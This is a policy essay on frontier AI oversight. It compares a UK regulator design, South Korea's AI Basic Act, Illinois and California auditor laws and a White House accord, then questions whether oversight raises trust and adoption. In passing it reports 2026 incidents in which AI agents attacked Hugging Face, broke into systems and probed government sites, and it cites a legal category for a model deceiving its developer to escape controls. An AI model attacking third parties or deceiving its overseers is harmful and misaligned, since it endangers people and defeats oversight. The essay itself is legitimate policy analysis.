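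AISI's July incident, in which its own test agents attacked real people, is another argument for separating testing from regulation. The Commons committee wants the regulator to have power over high-risk testing as well as releases. A separate regulator could inspect AISI's containment and stop an unsafe evaluation, provided the law covered public-sector testers. If AISI were the regulator, it would have to enforce those rules against itself.

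Separation does not protect against interference by ministers, so either design would need safeguards that the American testing centre lacks, such as a fixed term for its head.

### The price of a second body

The main drawback of a separate regulator is probably that it would need its own experts. If it hired them from AISI, it would weaken the institute it relied on for testing. But it would need at least a small technical team that can read a safety case, question AISI's methods and recognise when a company is evading a question. AISI could do most of the testing, under a legal duty to carry out the tests the regulator needs.

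Two bodies may also ask a developer for the same documents and reach different conclusions about the same model. A shared system for submitting evidence would reduce duplicate requests. Some disagreement would be useful, since a second opinion is one reason to have two bodies, but the law has to specify whose decision applies while they disagree.

The handover between them could take weeks, because AISI would have to write up a finding that the regulator could use in a legal order, and an unsafe agent would stay on sale in the meantime. An emergency power to suspend a service for a few days on preliminary evidence, followed by a quick hearing, would help. A merged regulator could act faster in theory, but it would also have to establish the facts and give the company a hearing.

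Creating the regulator would take longer still. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session, after which the regulator would need a leader, staff and detailed procedures. ControlAI's plan would save some of this time because AISI already exists, though the plan would still require an act of Parliament and a legal department. Parliament could first bring into force the duties to report incidents and to give AISI access, and have a minister enforce them until the regulator was ready. A minister would be a poor permanent enforcer, because companies could appeal to the government's other interests, but a temporary one would be better than no enforceable duties for several years.

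On balance, the case for separation depends more on independence than on candour. It also depends on how good the regulator's technical staff are. If Britain could staff only one strong team, giving AISI some enforcement powers would be safer than creating a new regulator that couldn't understand AISI's reports.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea already gives the technical work to an institute and enforcement to a ministry under its AI Basic Act, which came into force on 22 January 2026. The Korean AI Safety Institute had opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded laboratory. Article 12 of the Act allows the science minister to run such an institute.

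The institute's tasks under the Act include analysing AI risks, researching safety policy, developing evaluation methods and standards, and cooperating with other countries. It also helps companies meet the Act's safety duties. None of these tasks gives it the power to make a company hand over a model, order a fix or impose a fine. South Korea has therefore given its institute the basis in law that Britain promised AISI in 2025, without making it a regulator.

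The Ministry of Science and ICT holds the legal powers. Article 32 imposes safety duties on developers of systems trained with computation above a threshold, which the government has set at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. These developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. They must also have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report to the minister on what they have done.

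If the ministry suspects a breach, it can demand documents and send officials to inspect the company's premises. If it finds one, it can order the company to stop or correct it. The Act doesn't require anyone to get the ministry's approval before releasing a model.

The South Korean law's penalties are small. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, whereas the EU can fine a large developer 3% of its worldwide turnover. The ministry can fine a developer for neglecting the safety duties in Article 32 only if the developer disobeys an order to comply. It can also fine companies that don't tell users about certain uses of AI, and foreign companies that fail to appoint a required Korean representative.

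The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year for fines, and said it would investigate during that time only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of people's rights. South Korea has shown that a legislature can write this division of labour into law, but the first year of the grace period has not ended, so it is too early to know whether developers will stay candid with an institute that works beside an enforcer. Even after the grace period, a $20,000 fine would do little to deter a frontier developer, though an order to stop a breach might if it kept a product off the Korean market.

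The Korean model also separates roles less than the British committee proposes. The same ministry is responsible for the institute, enforces the safety duties and promotes the country's AI industry. Promoting the industry is one of the Act's main purposes. If the institute found a serious flaw in a leading Korean model, the minister deciding whether to act would also be responsible for helping the model's developer succeed.

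## Private auditors in the United States: state laws and the White House accord

Unlike South Korea, Illinois and California are trying a system in which private firms examine AI developers. The state decides whether a developer must have an audit, or who may carry one out, but no official has to test a model or judge whether it is safe enough to sell.

Illinois made audits compulsory for the largest frontier developers in July 2026. In September California passed two laws about the auditors, and six technology companies promised President Trump that they would submit to outside auditors voluntarily. The Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, so for now people can judge these arrangements only by their wording and by how auditing has worked elsewhere.

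### Illinois: an audit every year

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state senate and 110 to 0 in the house. California and New York already required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but only Illinois requires an independent audit as well, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

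The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a large company can't avoid the law by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law firm reads the Act as covering any developer whose models people in Illinois can use.

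From January 2028, each of these companies must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its models. The company chooses the thresholds and the safeguards. Akerman, another law firm, compares this to American securities law because Illinois requires companies to disclose what they do but doesn't rule on which models are good or bad.

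The auditor then checks whether the company has met these duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditing firm must be competent and have experience employing or hiring experts in frontier safety, but nobody licenses it. The company must show the auditor everything the auditor reasonably needs, but can require the auditor to read the material on company premises without taking notes or keeping copies.

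Suppose a developer promises in its framework to do live monitoring of every agent with internet access, but staff skip the monitoring for one model to save time. The auditor reports the gap, with the company's explanation and a recommendation. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The attorney general can then sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. The model stays on sale throughout, because the Act gives nobody the power to withdraw it.

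The maximum penalty for a first violation is less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. Bad publicity would probably cost the company more, particularly if customers or insurers read the report.

A second developer might promise only "appropriate" monitoring in its framework, do less than the first and still pass. The Act therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. It partly counters this by requiring each company to explain how it incorporates national and international standards. Once there are good standards for comparison, an unusually weak framework should stand out.

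The Act also leaves unclear how much the state will see. Officials get the redacted report and can ask for access to the report, but this access is also subject to redactions. Another clause exempts any unredacted report the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that legislators expected it to hold some, but no clause plainly obliges a company to hand one over.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-ins of summer 2026, which caused no known injuries, might not have been reportable.

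### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September. SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how auditors apply, what they must prove and when they can lose the designation.

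An applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency considers the applicant's expertise, independence and handling of conflicts of interest. The agency must also plan for suspending or removing auditors that misrepresent their work, fall short of proper standards or have poor cybersecurity. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology, but including them also lets AI companies help write the rules for their own auditors.

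The law expressly doesn't require any developer to hire a designated auditor or have an audit. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a voluntary, flexible framework and presents it as California acting on safety because Washington won't. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly describes a more ambitious earlier version, with a new state commission and audits against an "advanced safety standard", neither of which is in the signed law.

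A developer's main legal incentive to get an audit comes from one clause about lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The developer can use the audit to argue that it took reasonable care, and the injured person can argue that the audit was superficial. The clause doesn't mention passing the audit, so a report full of unrepaired faults could help the injured person.

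The signed law gives developers much weaker protection than the legal shield that critics of private certification fear. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026), a summary of an early version of the bill, certification might have protected developers from liability, which would have made a lenient certificate very valuable. Under the signed law, a weak audit may still impress a jury, but the court can hear about its weaknesses.

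AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with California law without registering with the same agency. A firm registers by supplying its contact details, certifications, standard procedure and a description of its services. It doesn't have to pass an examination, so registration is closer to a public directory with rules of conduct than to a medical licence.

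The auditor's report goes to the company it audited, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. The report must list what the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in its access. If the agency finds a violation by the auditor, it can refer the firm to the attorney general and, after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision, remove it from the register. Accountants are an exception because their own licensing board investigates them.

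The state agency expected an earlier version of the register to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The upper figure equals the entire budget of the federal testing centre. The law lets the agency recover its costs through registration fees. If 50 firms registered and the old estimate still held, the agency would have to charge each firm $100,000 to $200,000 a year to recover its full costs, which could drive out small specialist auditors.

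Illinois therefore requires audits but has no process for approving auditors. California, which does not require audits, does have such a process. Illinois could treat a Californian designation as evidence of competence, but California's agency will probably not start designating auditors until 2028, the year the first Illinois audits are due.

### The White House accord and evaluators on the inside

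On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The June executive order had offered developers a voluntary government review, whereas the accord relies on the companies and on auditors they hire.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and stops them from hacking into systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor checks it too, and an independent board committee receives both sets of reports. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

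Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. A company that ignores the accord breaks no law. The accord says only that turning its measures into law may make sense "over time". Signing it wouldn't meet Illinois' audit requirement, because the state accepts a federal substitute only if a federal law, regulation or guidance document requires audits at least as strict as its own.

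The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring thinks may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A standard written by a government institute after public consultation would be less open to that complaint than one competitors agreed on in private.

Anthropic and OpenAI have separately promised to host embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to this in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it. Embedded evaluators could question a decision before a launch or during training, which is when several of the summer's incidents happened. An auditor who comes once a year mostly examines decisions the company has already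 made.

Unless a law or contract prevents it, a company can restrict an embedded evaluator's access, edit the findings or end the arrangement. This autumn, for example, Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report. Evaluators who spend months beside a company's staff may also come to share their assumptions.

Amodei's November call for laws on testing, auditing and independent evaluators is a developer's position, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to hold it, since a law would make its competitors pay for scrutiny that Anthropic has already volunteered for. The proposal may still be sound, but a legislature that adopted it would have to decide who picks the evaluators, who pays them and what they may publish, and Anthropic's interests may differ from the public's on those points.

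### Are there enough auditors?

Supporters of private auditing expect private auditors to be quicker and more expert than a government body. Private firms can pay higher salaries than most governments, and several can work at once. Competition might also improve auditing methods, since California lets each applicant propose its own. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, supported both Californian bills as a "thoughtful and durable framework".

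The events of 2026 suggest another advantage of private auditors. The White House could stop the federal testing centre from publishing its assessments, but it has no such control over a private firm working under Illinois law. Congress could still override the state law.

There are few auditors to choose from now. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) complain in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois law describes a profession that doesn't exist. Three industry groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill as premature because, they said, there were no certified auditors, auditing methods or accepted safety standards. New York's legislature had earlier passed its own audit requirement, then dropped it after months of negotiation that industry heavily influenced.

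*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, replies that the 2028 start gives everyone time to prepare. This is fairly convincing for much of the auditing work. Security auditors already know how to check whether a company followed a procedure, and firms will train more people if they know they will have customers. It is less convincing where the auditor has to judge whether a company's risk assessment was good, because the science of testing is unreliable and a deadline won't make it reliable.

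### The auditor's client

The more serious objection is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and can choose a different one next year. All three state laws address conflicts of interest, some in more detail than others.

| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the fee depend on the result? | No | No | No specific rule, but pay must be reasonable |
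| Can the auditor have a financial interest in the developer? | No | It must manage conflicts so that they don't affect its judgement | Not if the interest could be expected to impair its independence |
| Can the auditor assess its own earlier work? | No specific rule | No specific rule | No |
| Can a former employee of the developer do the audit? | No specific rule | No specific rule | Only after 12 months, if they had a material role in the matter |
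| Can an auditor take a job with the developer? | No specific rule | No specific rule | Yes, but not while working on the audit |
| Can the developer choose its auditor? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An earlier draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it. Under the signed version, an auditor can finish a favourable report on a company and start negotiating for a job there days later.

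Banning fees that depend on the result stops the crudest abuse, but an auditor will still want next year's contract. The problem is worse than usual in this market because so few developers are large enough to need an audit. A specialist with three frontier developers as clients might lose a third of its income by writing one harsh report, while an accounting firm with hundreds of clients can afford to lose one.

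A developer could also ask several firms how they would interpret "substantially complied", the phrase in the Illinois Act, and hire the most lenient. If one auditor criticised it, the developer could pick another the next year without explaining why. Readers would at least see the change, because the published report must describe the audit's methods and carry the lead auditor's signature, although the developer may redact parts of it.

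AI auditors will not necessarily be lenient. Insurers and large customers may ignore reports from a firm known for easy passes, and careful developers will pay for an auditor that people trust. But this market pressure works only if outsiders can tell a good audit from a bad one, and they will often see only a redacted report. An outside firm is more independent than the Boeing employees who certified parts of the 737 MAX, but it still depends on the developer for income.

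Illinois could fix much of this while keeping private auditors. It already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering the law, so it could collect audit fees the same way, assign an auditor to each developer and pay the auditor itself. Developers could then no longer dismiss an auditor for criticizing them. A developer might fairly object if the state assigned it a firm that also worked for a rival, so it would need a right to challenge the assignment.

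### Standards and second checks

Even if the state pays for audits, somebody has to define what makes one competent. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". California's AB 1405 requires recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which allows for the possibility that none are. A government institute is well placed to write these standards. It could specify how long testers should spend trying to break a safeguard, which filters they should switch off, and how they should score a model that cheats. AB 1405 already lists publications by NIST, the parent body of the federal testing centre, among the standards an auditor may use.

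An institute could also check the auditors' work. As signed, AB 1405 mostly relies on someone reporting misconduct, and neither state has a routine programme for repeating audits. Congress responded to a similar problem with company accounts in 2002, after the Enron scandal, by creating a board that inspects the firms auditing listed companies.

An AI institute could repeat a sample of each auditor's tests, or give every auditor the same model with a hidden flaw and see which ones found it. It could pass the results to California's agency, which would decide whether an auditor kept its designation. The institute would then have considerable influence over auditors without any power over developers.

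Inspectors can recheck an auditor's work only if the evidence has been kept. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years, but Illinois lets developers stop auditors from copying or retaining material. An inspector in Illinois might therefore find an auditor's conclusion with nothing to support it. The state could solve this by requiring the developer to keep a sealed copy of everything the auditor saw, which inspectors could open later.

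Some tests should stay with government. A private firm can check that a developer followed its biosecurity procedure, but a test that uses classified knowledge of weapons needs people with security clearances. Stein and colleagues recommend a similar split.

A June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), puts both halves of this arrangement, the Commerce Department's testing centre and "independent verification", in the same title. But if the White House could suppress the centre's findings about auditors, as it did the centre's assessments of models, checking the auditors would be of little use to the public.

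## Whether safety oversight raises trust and speeds adoption

British politicians tend to present oversight of AI as good for growth as well as for safety. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers promised in February 2025 that the renamed AISI would help "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake". In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that Britain had to spread AI through its economy and society, but that "this will not happen if AI is not trusted". The Liberal Democrat MP Victoria Collins (2025) wrote in *We must build public trust in AI and shift the culture* that "without trust, AI adoption will falter".

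The argument that safety oversight speeds adoption by raising trust is popular partly because it spares politicians a choice between safety and growth, so it deserves scrutiny. Oversight can raise output this way only if it makes AI systems safer or shows which ones are safe. People must then notice, trust AI more as a result, and use it more because they trust it. That extra use must also produce value. If any of these steps fails, the economic argument fails too, although the oversight might still prevent harm.

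There is some evidence that oversight improves safety, since AISI's testing has led developers to fix weaknesses. Whether greater safety then raises trust and speeds adoption depends on what buyers know and what they could lose.

### A buyer who can't test the product

Suppose a company is considering an AI product that it can't test itself. It thinks the product has a chance p of being safe. The company gains V if the product is safe and loses L if it isn't, and adopting it costs c either way. It should adopt the product if

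pV − (1 − p)L > c

With the invented numbers p = 0.6, V = L = 100 and c = 30, the left side is 60 − 40 = 20. This is less than 30, so the company declines.

Now suppose a government institute tests every such product and publishes the results. Its test passes 90% of safe products and 20% of unsafe ones. Of 100 products, 54 of the 60 safe ones and 8 of the 40 unsafe ones pass. So 54 of the 62 products that pass are safe, and a published pass raises p to 0.87.

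| What the buyer knows | p | Left side of the formula | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about any test | 0.60 | 20 | Declines |
| The product passed | 0.87 | 74 | Adopts |
| The product failed | 0.16 | −68 | Declines |
| The product passed a lax test, which 80% of unsafe products also pass | 0.63 | 26 | Declines |

If the institute keeps the result confidential, p stays at 0.6 and the buyer still declines. If the developers quietly fix half of the unsafe products after seeing their results, 80 of the 100 products are safe and adopting one is worth 60, twice what it costs, but a buyer who hasn't heard about the repairs will still turn it down. Buyers might eventually learn from the lack of accidents, but that takes years, and developers replace their models within months.

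The White House therefore gave up most of this benefit when it told the American testing centre to stop publishing its assessments. AISI publishes a lot but doesn't pass or fail models, so a bank that reads its findings on GPT-6 Astra still has to work out what they mean for the version it can buy.

Making the test compulsory doesn't help buyers if the result stays secret and the product goes on sale regardless. If the law keeps failed products off the market, buyers can infer that any product on sale has passed, as long as they know about the law and believe that somebody enforces it. A duty to publish every result would also inform buyers, and would stop developers from advertising their passes while hiding their failures.

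The same test can reduce adoption among buyers who are already confident. A company that starts with p = 0.8 values the product at 60 and would buy it without any test. The test fails 24 of every 100 such products, only 8 of which are safe, and the company now rejects all 24. It adopts less AI but is better off, because avoiding 16 unsafe products outweighs losing 8 safe ones. Since published testing speeds adoption among wary buyers but slows it among confident ones, its overall effect depends partly on which group is more common.

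### What people say they want

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey on the subject, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. KPMG, whose member firms sell advice on AI, partly funded it, but a University of Melbourne team ran it independently. The team surveyed people between November 2024 and January 2025 (Knowles, 2025, *Global study reveals public trust is lagging growing AI adoption*).

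Of the respondents, 54% were wary of trusting AI and 70% thought it needed regulation. The researchers also asked about a list of safeguards, such as human oversight and monitoring for accuracy, and 83% said these would make them more willing to trust a system. Independent third-party assurance was the least popular safeguard, but 74% still said it would help.

British surveys have found similar results. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72% of 3,513 UK residents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* explains that the survey used a panel recruited by random sampling, which is better than the volunteer panels used in many polls. Modhvadia's *How do people feel about AI?* says the earlier survey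 left out Northern Ireland, but only about 3% of the UK population lives there, so the omission can't explain the ten-point rise.

CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that 89% of respondents in a later poll by the same institute supported an independent regulator. Imogen Parker, who works at the institute, concludes in *Great (public) expectations* (2025) that making sure AI is "safe before sale" is necessary to build confidence and enable deployment.

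The polls are good evidence that people want rules, but weaker evidence that rules would change what anyone does, because respondents can ask for a safeguard without paying or waiting for it. The wording also matters. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024) reports a poll from that year in which 56% of Britons wanted policymakers to be cautious about making new laws, to avoid unintended consequences. The same person could sincerely want both rules and caution in making them. ITIF, an American think tank, is generally sceptical of technology regulation, while the Ada Lovelace Institute generally favours it.

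Gillespie and colleagues modelled what predicts trust in AI. People who thought current rules were adequate, and had confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI, were much more likely to trust it. Together, these views predicted trust more strongly than expected benefits, knowledge of AI or fear of its risks did. The perceived adequacy of regulation also correlated with use of AI (r = 0.45), though less strongly than with trust (r = 0.67).

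A correlation from a single survey can't establish which came first. People who enjoy using AI may assume that it is properly regulated. The income figures suggest something like this, since 69% of high earners considered existing rules sufficient but only 28% of low earners did. High and low earners in any one country live under the same AI laws, so the gap must come largely from something else, such as experience with AI or general faith in institutions.

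Across the 47 countries, 83% of respondents were unaware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. Awareness was lowest in the Czech Republic, at 5%, even though the EU's AI Act had become law months before the survey. Most of the Act's duties had not yet taken effect, so awareness may have grown since. Few people anywhere are likely to have heard of a technical report by AISI when so few Czech respondents knew of the world's best-known AI law.

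Oversight might still affect public trust indirectly. Few airline passengers know how regulators certify aircraft, but they know that somebody does it, and airlines and insurers know the details. For AI, hospital buyers, insurers and journalists could pass on what the testers find. The opinions of a few thousand professional buyers would then matter more than national polls.

### Use has grown faster than trust

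Chatbot use in the United States appears to have grown even as confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell, which suggests that distrust is not the main thing holding AI back. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults conducted in February 2026, found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though a change in the question makes the comparison imperfect. Over the same period, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67%.

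Americans weren't enthusiastic about AI either. Forty per cent expected it to harm society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected it to do good. Sixty-three per cent thought it was advancing too quickly. Adults under 30 were more pessimistic than older adults about its effect on society, yet people under 50 were twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT.

The Melbourne survey found a similar pattern in 17 countries it had also covered in 2022. The share of people there who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 50% that year to 41% in 2024, while use at work rose. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI* reports that even Britons who have had good personal experiences with AI remain concerned about its effect on society.

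The buyer's formula helps explain this. Take a person using a free chatbot to plan a holiday, with c = 0 and only 10 to gain or lose. At p = 0.6 the left side is 6 − 4 = 2. Because this is above zero, the person uses the chatbot despite having the same doubts that made the company decline. Distrust reduces use when mistakes or installation are expensive, but it hardly matters when a product is free to try and the worst likely result is a bad restaurant recommendation.

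Trust may still help adoption. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, people in emerging economies trusted AI more than people in advanced economies (57% against 39%) and also used it more (80% against 58%), though younger populations and higher hopes of economic gain could produce the same pattern. More Americans might use chatbots if they trusted the government to regulate them. But use has risen rapidly despite distrust, so "will not happen" is too strong, at least for the consumer market.

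### The agent incidents of summer 2026

The summer of 2026 offers a rough test of how frightening news about AI affects its use. METR's investigation found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its Claude models, and in September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed American government websites.

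The Commons committee says the incidents damaged trust. Its chair, Liam Byrne, said in September that public concern about badly governed AI had "multiplied" within a week, according to LBC's *Haigh warns of ‘huge risk’ from AI*. He gave no figures. By then several AI executives were also calling for tighter oversight, and their warnings may have contributed as much as the incidents to any rise in concern that week.

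The Pew Research Center's *Young adults concerned about AI* (2026) provides a good baseline for measuring any change in public concern. It surveyed 3,488 American adults from 22 to 28 June, about two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The figure had been 50% a year earlier (Faverio and Kikuchi, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, 2026) and 37% in 2021. Concern had risen a lot before any of these attacks, but had nearly levelled off. A rise of five or more points on the same question after July would suggest that the incidents had an effect, while a rise of two points could be sampling error.

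People didn't stop using ChatGPT in large numbers, whatever they thought of OpenAI's agents. It had 1.2 billion weekly users by the end of September, up from the 800 million that Sam Altman announced in October 2025.

This is only weak evidence about the wider claim, because the total covers the whole world and a full year, and OpenAI launched a new model in September that will have attracted users. ChatGPT might have grown faster without the incidents. The agents also attacked third parties, so someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails had little new reason to fear for their own safety. The number of weekly users also doesn't measure what people entrust to the product. An employee may keep asking ChatGPT questions while the employer shelves a plan to give an agent access to its customer database.

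Sales of agents that can act inside a company's systems would be a better test. If they slowed after July while use of ordinary chatbots kept growing, that would support the committee's view for the products that worry it most. Even then, the result would show that accidents reduce adoption, but not that a regulator restores it. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told people in September to have confidence in Britain's safeguards, but the public knows that a minister's reassurance takes much less effort than an inspection.

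### Why firms hesitate

Companies have more to lose than holidaymakers, so the trust argument should apply more strongly to them. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee expects effective safeguards to give businesses, especially small ones, the confidence to adopt AI. This is plausible because a firm with eight employees, unlike a large bank, can't hire its own testers and has to rely on someone else's judgement.

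*Assuring growth*, a Social Market Foundation paper (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024), argues that mandatory standards would speed AI adoption by firms and public bodies. It cites *The Economist*, which attributed companies' slow adoption largely to "concerns about data security, biased algorithms and hallucinations". Hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact.

AISI mostly does not study these dangers, and Collins criticised ministers for dropping bias from its work. A shop worried that a chatbot will invent a refund policy learns very little from a test of whether the underlying model can help make a pathogen. In Pew's February survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Data protection regulators are better placed to address that fear than a laboratory that studies severe risks.

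AISI's work and business buyers' concerns overlap most in cybersecurity. A company that gives an agent access to its network has good reason to care whether the agent will exceed its instructions or let an attacker take control of it. AISI's work on agents should therefore matter more to business buyers as they move from chatbots to agents.

When the Office for National Statistics surveyed British firms in 2023, the most common obstacle to using AI was difficulty finding a use for it, followed by cost and a lack of skills. A safety certificate wouldn't help a firm that can't find a use for AI. However, the survey predates capable agents, and firms that have since found a use may now have safety concerns that they didn't have in 2023.

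Oversight could also save firms work, even if it doesn't make them more trusting. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, a December 2026 paper from the industry body techUK, points out that most organisations running essential services buy their AI rather than build it. If one supplier's evidence could satisfy many buyers, each would save money on checks.

In the earlier example, suppose that 15 of the buyer's cost of 30 goes on its own checks, and that a shared report makes those checks unnecessary without giving the buyer any new information. The cost falls to 15, and the buyer adopts the product at the original value of 20 with p still at 0.6. I find this a more convincing route from oversight to adoption than a general rise in public trust, because procurement officers read such reports. Buyers have to accept the report for this to work, so the tester needs a good reputation,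 but not necessarily the power to fine.

### Public services and people who can't choose

In public services, the person who bears the risk often isn't the one who decides. When a council chooses software for its social workers, for example, a disabled resident bears the consequences. In the buyer's formula, the council may count its own savings in V but only a small part of the resident's losses in L. It could therefore adopt the software too readily, and the resident can decline only by protesting.

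UK public opinion is fairly hostile to AI in public services. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) describes a poll of more than 2,000 UK adults commissioned by Nesta, a British innovation charity. Only 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly. 41% called AI dangerous and said that public bodies shouldn't use it, while 29% wanted them to adopt it widely.

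People seem much more relaxed when asked about data. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT public engagement survey 2025/2026* found that 75% were comfortable with the public sector using data to uncover patterns, a description that also fits much of AI.

Distrust can stop a public project. In 2020, British ministers abandoned an algorithm for awarding exam grades within days of publishing the results, after pupils protested that it was unfair. An independent check beforehand might have caught the problem, or at least warned ministers how people would react. AISI's type of testing would not have helped, because the algorithm was a simple statistical model rather than frontier AI.

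Explaining how a system works may increase support for it. Nesta consulted the public about Magic Notes, a tool that writes up social workers' conversations. Support rose as people learned how it worked and how staff reviewed its output, according to TechRound's *Public don't trust tech companies, reports find*. An executive at Beam, which makes the tool, said that 86% of the public and of people who use social care thought it would benefit services overall. Beam has an interest in that figure, and people who have spent hours discussing a product with its supporters may not be typical. Still, learning about a specific tool and its safeguard probably reassured people more than a national regulator's existence would.

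The participants gave an opinion but didn't have to use anything, so an experiment on behaviour could show more. A health service might introduce the same assistant in 40 clinics, give patients at 20 of them a short independent safety report, and count how many patients at each clinic agree to its use. A second version could tell some patients that the assessor can withdraw the assistant, and others that it can only advise. That would test whether regulatory powers increase trust beyond the effect of the assessment itself. This is the question that matters for AISI, and the opinion polls don't address it.

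Attacks that no buyer of AI could have prevented can also damage public trust. The Associated Press reports that a cyberattack in late November 2026 forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, and that Burnham said AI tools had enabled it. Claimants may well become warier of AI in the benefits system as a result, even though the attack isn't evidence of whether the department's own AI is safe. Testing a product may not restore trust that people lost for reasons unrelated to it.

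### From more use to more output

Wider adoption isn't always beneficial. In the Melbourne survey, two-thirds of employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. These employees already trust AI too much for at least some tasks. An official-looking safety badge could make them check even less, particularly if they assume a badge that covers cyberattacks also covers factual accuracy.

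Good oversight would persuade people to rely on AI where it works and doubt it where it doesn't. That might raise output while reducing total use, as happened with the trusting buyer who stopped buying failed products. A government that measures success by the number of users would record that as a failure. In June 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, called trust "absolutely critical to adoption" and repeated her aim of making Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7 (Kendall 2026, *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*). The speed of adoption is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether the AI is any good.

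The committee thinks AI could add £400 billion a year to the economy after ten years. If better oversight accounted for a tenth of that, it would be worth £40 billion a year. Even a thousandth would be worth £400 million a year, more than three times the extra £120 million AISI received in October. A small effect on adoption could therefore justify a testing institute's budget. But a rule that delayed useful products could cost more than the enforcing body's budget.

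### Selling assurance abroad

British firms could also earn money by testing and certifying other people's AI. The committee thinks Britain could lead the world in exporting these assurance services, which it expects to bring growth and influence over how AI develops.

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways cite the most ambitious forecast, by the investment firm Juniper Ventures, that the world market for AI assurance technology will grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. If British companies won about 8.5% of that market, which was Britain's share of the cybersecurity market in 2022, they would earn almost $24 billion (£18 billion) a year.

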